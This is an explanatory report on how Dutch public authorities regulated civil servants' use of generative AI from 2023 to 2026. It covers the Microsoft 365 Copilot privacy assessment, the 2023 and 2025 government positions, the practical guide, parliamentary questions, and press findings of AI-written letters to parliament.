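| Inaccurate personal data | Users may not notice that Copilot has generated something false about a person | Medium |
| Lack of transparency | Microsoft did not document exactly which data it collected about the use of Copilot | Low |
| Re-identification | Microsoft could keep coded usage data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days, and might trace them back to that person | Medium |

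The legal advice of 2023 had focused mainly on the origin of the training data, but none of these four risks concerned it. Even a large customer with a contract struggled to find out what the supplier did with data about the customer's staff.

The DPIA advised against using Copilot until Microsoft had taken measures for all four risks. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst narrowed this advice to uses that involve personal data, because it saw little or no risk in uses such as writing a short text about an event for residents. SLM Rijk allowed current pilots to continue if they stayed manageable, which could mean good internal supervision, no high-risk applications and no use aimed at processing personal data, such as summarising objection letters.

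Customers also had to do some of the work themselves. Copilot relies on an organisation's existing access rights, so it can bring up sensitive files that someone forgot to protect. The municipal service warned that Microsoft offered consumer versions of Copilot inside its business software, even where an organisation had blocked Copilot. Administrators had to switch these off separately, or employees could use a non-contracted tool in a contracted environment.

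The algorithm assessment went worse than the DPIA. SLM Rijk began a FRAIA, the English name for the IAMA, to gain experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system like Copilot, and looked for additional methods and guidance. This was a problem for the provisional position, which requires an assessment for every use and gives the IAMA as its example. The method may work better for one defined task than for a whole product, but SLM Rijk's experience shows that organisations could not simply complete an IAMA for a general assistant.

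In negotiations, Microsoft agreed to tell SLM Rijk more by 4 April 2025 about what data it processed, why, and how long it kept them. In September, SURF withdrew its advice against using Copilot and recommended restraint instead. Microsoft (2025) reported that SLM Rijk also advised responsible adoption. By then, the 2025 position had replaced the provisional one.

The two medium risks were substantial. In one test, Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles, each with a reference to the same article, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Microsoft also kept coded usage data for up to 18 months, which the consultancy Privacy Company considered excessive. Privacy Company rated the other risks as low only if institutions took the recommended measures themselves, such as blocking access to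 Bing.

Kimmijser (2026) wrote in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, an update Microsoft published on 27 May, that the latest reassessment left the advice unchanged. The same two medium risks remained. Microsoft maintains that organisations can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR and are responsible for making sure users understand what kind of tool it is.

### The nine follow-up actions

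Van Huffelen ended her letter with nine actions that the Ministry of the Interior would lead:

1. Communicate the position clearly within central government.
2. Share it with other public authorities and work out the next steps with them.
3. Make an inventory of generative AI initiatives in central government.
4. Join pilots in safe, controlled environments and set up a community for sharing lessons.
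5. Talk to suppliers about offering generative AI responsibly to individual employees in the government's existing office environment.
6. Write a guide for central government organisations.
7. Share knowledge about safe use through training and meetings.
8. Tighten the shared purchasing terms to cover generative AI, including security, transparency, non-discrimination, privacy and sustainability.
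9. Take an active part in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

The inventory, the guide and the new purchasing terms are the easiest to check, because each should exist as a document. None of the nine actions had its own deadline.

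## Reactions, the 2025 replacement and use in practice

Central government organisations often read the provisional position as a complete ban on generative AI, although Van Huffelen had written that it was not one. The Ministry of the Interior (Ministerie van BZK) acknowledged this on 29 August 2025 in its answers to 86 questions from parliament's digital affairs committee, published in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025). Organisations also found the DPIA and the IAMA very demanding, especially for uses with little impact, which discouraged them when they were considering a new tool. The ministry had already told parliament in April 2025 that organisations found the position unclear in places and often too restrictive.

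The Data Protection Authority had instead worried that the draft left organisations too much room to deviate. Both complaints can be fair, because the final text leaves some terms undefined. A cautious manager could treat that as a reason to forbid everything, while a less cautious one could treat it as permission.

The ministry's account of the complaints gives no numbers and names no organisations. The complaints came from the bodies that had to carry out the assessments, so they are good evidence that the procedure was a burden, but weaker evidence that it was too heavy for the risks involved.

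### The January 2024 vision

The government-wide vision that was to contain the next version of the rules came out on 18 January 2024, just over five weeks after the position and too soon for organisations to have gained much experience. The letter in which Ministerie van BZK and two other ministries presented the vision contains no revised rules for officials. BZK's decision note of March 2025 still described the December 2023 position as the one in force.

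The vision covers society as a whole. Its four principles are that people in the Netherlands should develop and use generative AI safely and fairly, and that the technology should serve human welfare and autonomy and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. For the government's own use, the letter announced a guide for central government organisations and stricter purchasing terms, both promised by Van Huffelen in December. The full document, the Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*, added a yearly monitor of how public authorities develop and use the technology.

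The letter was more welcoming to generative AI than the position. The cabinet wanted the government to run its own experiments, within the law, to find out the risks and opportunities in practice. It also wrote that the government would not use generative AI where it did great harm to people and the planet. That commitment never became a measurable limit, and in August 2025 the ministry said it had chosen not to set standards for the carbon emissions of AI models, so that organisations would have as much room as possible to experiment.

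### The 2025 position

For the review, the ministry collected comments within central government and then negotiated a text with the associations of municipalities, provinces and water authorities. The council that coordinates digital policy across government approved the text on 11 February 2025, and the ministries' CIOs passed it without debate eight days later. State Secretary Zsolt Szabó sent it to parliament on 22 April.

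*Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, the new text from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, opens with the opportunities. It allows organisations to buy, build or use generative AI if they obey the law, have a clear purpose, analyse the risks, involve the right people and make agreements with suppliers.

| Subject | Provisional position (2023) | 2025 position |
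|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Central government organisations and their suppliers | All public authorities and their suppliers |
| Risk analysis | At least a pre-scan DPIA and an algorithm assessment, such as the IAMA, for each unique case | A risk analysis for each specific application; the organisation chooses the method, but the GDPR's rules on DPIAs still apply |
| Whose advice | The CIO and the data protection officer | "The right roles", and as diverse a group of experts as possible |
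| Free tools | In principle not permitted where there is a risk of breaking the law, unless supplier and user demonstrably comply | Not permitted on consumer terms, even for individual use |
| Testing | Same conditions as other use | Permitted in a controlled environment outside normal operations, without sensitive or confidential data |
| Open source | Preferred | Preferred where possible, but not at the expense of security |
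| European products | Not among the conditions | Recommended |

The new position loosened the procedure. In its decision note, Ministerie van BZK said it had made room for innovation partly by putting less emphasis on specific risk analyses. When MPs asked in August why the new position put less emphasis on risk analyses, the ministry denied that it did and said it only offered more flexibility. The two statements are compatible if the note meant particular methods such as the IAMA. A ministry that wants a contracted tool to simplify public web pages can now choose a lighter check and no longer has to ask two named officials for advice, although the GDPR still requires the data protection officer's advice on a full DPIA.

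The position lists questions for organisations to consider instead of setting a fixed method. Does the technology solve an important problem that nothing else can? Has the organisation looked at alternatives with less impact? Does it have a plan for the technology's limitations, and can it stop quickly if something goes wrong? The ministry took some of these questions from advice on ChatGPT that the provinces' association wrote for its members. The first question is hard to satisfy if taken literally, because people can do tasks such as shortening a memo without AI.

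The rule on free tools, by contrast, became stricter. The 2025 position drops the exception for tools proven to comply with the law. Van Huffelen had based the ban on doubts about legal compliance, which a supplier might one day resolve. Szabó's reason is that the government can't make agreements with a supplier on consumer terms, and evidence about training data wouldn't change that. The ban now covers even harmless prompts, such as asking free ChatGPT for a presentation title.

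Some consumer AI, such as AI answers in search results and automatic website translation, is hard to avoid. Under the position, employees are only asked to use it conscientiously. If a supplier adds an AI function to existing software and offers it solely on consumer terms, the ministry wants organisations to switch it off.

The new wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers small business subscriptions on a supplier's standard business terms. The 2023 rule covered every service on standard terms, but the 2025 rule mentions only consumer terms, so these subscriptions seem to fall outside the ban. The organisation would still have to arrange what happens to its data, how long the supplier keeps them and whether the supplier may retrain its models on users' prompts, but business terms appear to be an acceptable way to do so under the position.

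The ministry also relaxed its approach to copyright. In August it advised organisations to have suppliers state in the contract that their training data do not infringe copyright and that they will keep monitoring this. The customer can rely on that statement in a dispute but still doesn't see the data, so it is a weaker assurance than the demonstrable compliance Van Huffelen had required of suppliers of free tools.

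According to the decision note, public authorities had until the end of 2025 to comply. The trade magazine Computable reported this transition period, but it does not appear in the position or in Szabó's letter. The transition period made sense for municipalities and provinces, which the provisional position had not covered, but it gave central government organisations little extra freedom, since their restrictions on free tools dated from 2023 and the GDPR applied throughout.

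### The practical guide

Szabó published the position with the Dutch government's guide *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*. The guide is not binding and creates no new duties. It takes an organisation through choosing a purpose, finding the right people, assigning responsibilities, analysing risks, and buying or building a system. Organisations can write their own version with stricter rules, for example if they handle a lot of confidential information.

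The guide's most useful addition is a group of everyday uses with relatively low impact, such as brainstorming, finding information, checking code, and translating or simplifying text. An organisation can introduce these more easily, after an analysis and with the responsible manager's approval. The provisional position did not specify who could give approval, so the guide fills a gap, though only with a recommendation. For contact with citizens, selection procedures and decision support, the guide calls risk analyses essential and suggests using contracted systems.

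This division puts text editing in the low-impact group, but the impact depends on the text. An official who simplifies a leaflet about opening hours can quickly check the result. In a minister's answer to parliament, a small change in wording can change what the minister has promised.

### What the ministry told parliament

The committee's 86 questions were mostly about how the position would work in practice. Several MPs asked about labelling. The ministry answered that the guide and the EU's AI Act required AI-generated content to be recognisable as such, and that a person must check and edit it before publication. It had not agreed on a label, but said it would look into ways of telling citizens that a text had come from generative AI if trials showed that the technology was suitable for direct contact with them.

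The legal duty is also narrower than the answer suggests. Article 50(4) of the AI Act exempts published text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A letter that a minister has read and signed may well be exempt.

When asked who is responsible if false information from generative AI ends up in an official document, the ministry replied that each organisation has to assign responsibility itself, for instance in a table of roles. It correctly added that AI is a tool and can't bear responsibility, but it didn't identify the person who does.

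The ministry's answers on monitoring were the weakest. MPs asked how the government would check that organisations carried out risk analyses, and whether it would switch off an application that had none. In reply to both questions, the ministry pointed to a general answer about regulators, including the Data Protection Authority and the European Commission's AI Office. That answer describes how the regulators divide their work, but not what happens to an application without a risk analysis. The guide itself states that it needs no central supervision. Outsiders can't rely on the public Algorithm Register to check either, because organisations have to register only high-risk systems and algorithms with a significant impact, and much generative AI is neither.

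The ministry relied mainly on offering officials a safe alternative to keep them away from free tools. Organisations could also ask their IT providers to block websites, but this was their own responsibility. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was already unavailable on central government devices under a separate policy on apps from countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands. The ministry named no consequences for employees who used forbidden tools, and said it was difficult to find out how many did.

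MPs also asked whether AI would help the government meet its target for cutting its own costs. The ministry thought generative AI could raise productivity, but said it was not a general solution. It said AI could even hinder work that involves decisions or depends heavily on context. This is close to what CIO Rijk's quick scan had found two years earlier. The ministry still had no figures on the time officials saved.

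### What became of the 2023 promises

The guide for central government organisations took sixteen months and became a guide for all public authorities. The purchasing terms took longer. By August 2025, the ministry had only asked a government centre for information security and privacy to start a project on buying AI, which would include additional terms and training for buyers. Both positions depend on contracts, but for at least twenty months organisations had to negotiate with AI suppliers without the new shared terms that Van Huffelen had promised.

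The inventory of initiatives fared worst. The ministry had described some projects to parliament in December 2024, but in August 2025 it said the experiments were developing too quickly for a single overview. It couldn't give figures on which organisations used generative AI most. The research organisation TNO was due to deliver a government-wide monitor in the third quarter of 2025.

Other promises were easier to keep. The government's digital academy offered a basic course on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and a new platform let public authorities share examples. Van Huffelen's promise to take an active part in the AI Act negotiations came late, because negotiators in Brussels had reached a provisional political agreement on 8 December 2023, three days before her letter.

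### Known uses

When MPs asked for concrete pilots in central government, provinces or municipalities since 2024, the ministry described nine. None belonged to a central government organisation. They included:

- Guus, a chatbot that answers residents' questions from the website of the municipality of Goes;
- PZH-Assist, an internal chatbot that the province of South Holland built as a safe alternative to tools such as ChatGPT;
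- Sammie, which answered questions from officials in North Brabant about nitrogen policy and cited the document and page number for each answer;
- a trial in West Friesland in which AI summarised intake interviews with jobseekers and suggested questions;
- a year-long test of Microsoft 365 Copilot in Breda.

Montferland's locally run chatbot is the only one of the nine examples for which the ministry mentioned a DPIA. The other organisations may also have carried one out. Because the list is a selection of promising examples, it can't show how well organisations followed the rules.

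Ministries may still have been using the technology despite their absence. Elsewhere in its answers, the ministry said that many central government organisations were experimenting with generative AI for communication and policy documents, usually in closed test environments and without intending to publish the results. It couldn't rule out that some public communication had already involved AI, and the Ministry of General Affairs was making an inventory. As far as the ministry knew, no public authority let generative AI make decisions.

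The provisional position may have pushed ministries towards closed trials while provinces and municipalities, which it didn't cover, moved ahead. But local authorities also deal with residents more directly and have more obvious uses for a public chatbot, so the list alone can't show that the rules caused the difference.

### The Volkskrant investigation

The clearest evidence of rule-breaking came from the Volkskrant, which in November 2026 published an analysis of 3,597 letters and answers that the cabinet had sent to parliament between 23 February, when it took office, and 24 October. Cabinet members had signed 76 documents, about 2% of the total, that the detection program Pangram classified as wholly or partly written by AI. Two letters consisted entirely of AI text, while others contained a single paragraph of it. Skipr's *VWS-medewerkers gebruikten gratis AI-tool voor Kamervragen*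 (2026) reported that none of the 76 mentioned the use of AI.

Staff at the Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport were among those who had used the free version of ChatGPT. The transition period had ended before the first of these documents went to parliament, so their use clearly breached the 2025 position. The ministry's approach to enforcement left compliance to each organisation, and this case showed its weakness, because the managers who should have stopped the practice knew about it.

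One example involved the ministry responsible for the rules. *Kamerleden stellen AI-vragen aan bewindspersonen om AI-antwoorden terug te krijgen*, on the weblog GeenStijl, quotes the Volkskrant's finding that an answer to an MP from Eric van der Burg, State Secretary for the Interior, about Chinese charging stations at government buildings was mostly chatbot text. The MP's questions had also come from a chatbot. This doesn't establish a breach of the rules, because the officials may have used a contracted tool.

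The same caution applies to the figure of 76. A detector estimates whether a text resembles the output of a language model. It can't identify which product an official used, on what terms, with which data or after what risk analysis. All 76 documents could in theory have come from permitted tools. An official who pastes a confidential report into free ChatGPT and then writes a memo without AI breaks the rules, but a detector would have nothing to find. The breach at the health ministry came to light because ministries answered the newspaper's questions.

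Detectors also make mistakes. In a collection of this size, a program that wrongly flagged one human text in a hundred would produce about 36 false results, and one that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about four. Official Dutch is formulaic, which may make it harder to tell human text from AI text. Ministries confirmed that they used AI as an aid, so the general finding is credible, but the result for any single letter is less certain.

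The officials involved said they had mainly used chatbots to improve their own texts, according to Dagblad010's *Ministers informeren de Tweede Kamer met AI-teksten Bron* (2026). Nobody could verify this because the officials had not kept their prompts, and ministries usually couldn't reconstruct how the passages had ended up in the letters. The 2025 position contains no rule on keeping prompts. Without the prompts, a ministry can't easily tell whether an official entered personal data or whether the chatbot supplied the substance of an answer. If chatbot conversations count as documents under the Open Government Act, ministries may have to search for them when someone requests information.

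MPs also had reason to be careful with criticism. In October, Investico's *Bijna de helft van alle Kamerleden sprak dit jaar door AI*, an investigation with the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, used the same detector on parliamentary debates. It found that 68 MPs had delivered largely AI-generated texts, in almost 300 contributions since January. The government's position doesn't apply to MPs, but the result suggests that the ministries' use of AI was part of a wider habit in The Hague.

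Van Houwelingen, an MP for Forum for Democracy, had already asked on 16 September, in *Het gebruik van Artificial Intelligence (AI) door de premier* (2026), whether the way Prime Minister Rob Jetten had used AI to write messages, including on social media, conflicted with government guidelines. He also asked for some of the prompts. The 2025 position covers all government organisations and lists administrators among the people it affects, but it doesn't specify whether a politician's social media posts count as government work. On 8 October the Volkskrant reported that Jetten had misinformed parliament about his use of AI, and Van Houwelingen submitted further questions the next day. Jetten replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (2026), less than two weeks before the newspaper published its findings about the rest of the cabinet.
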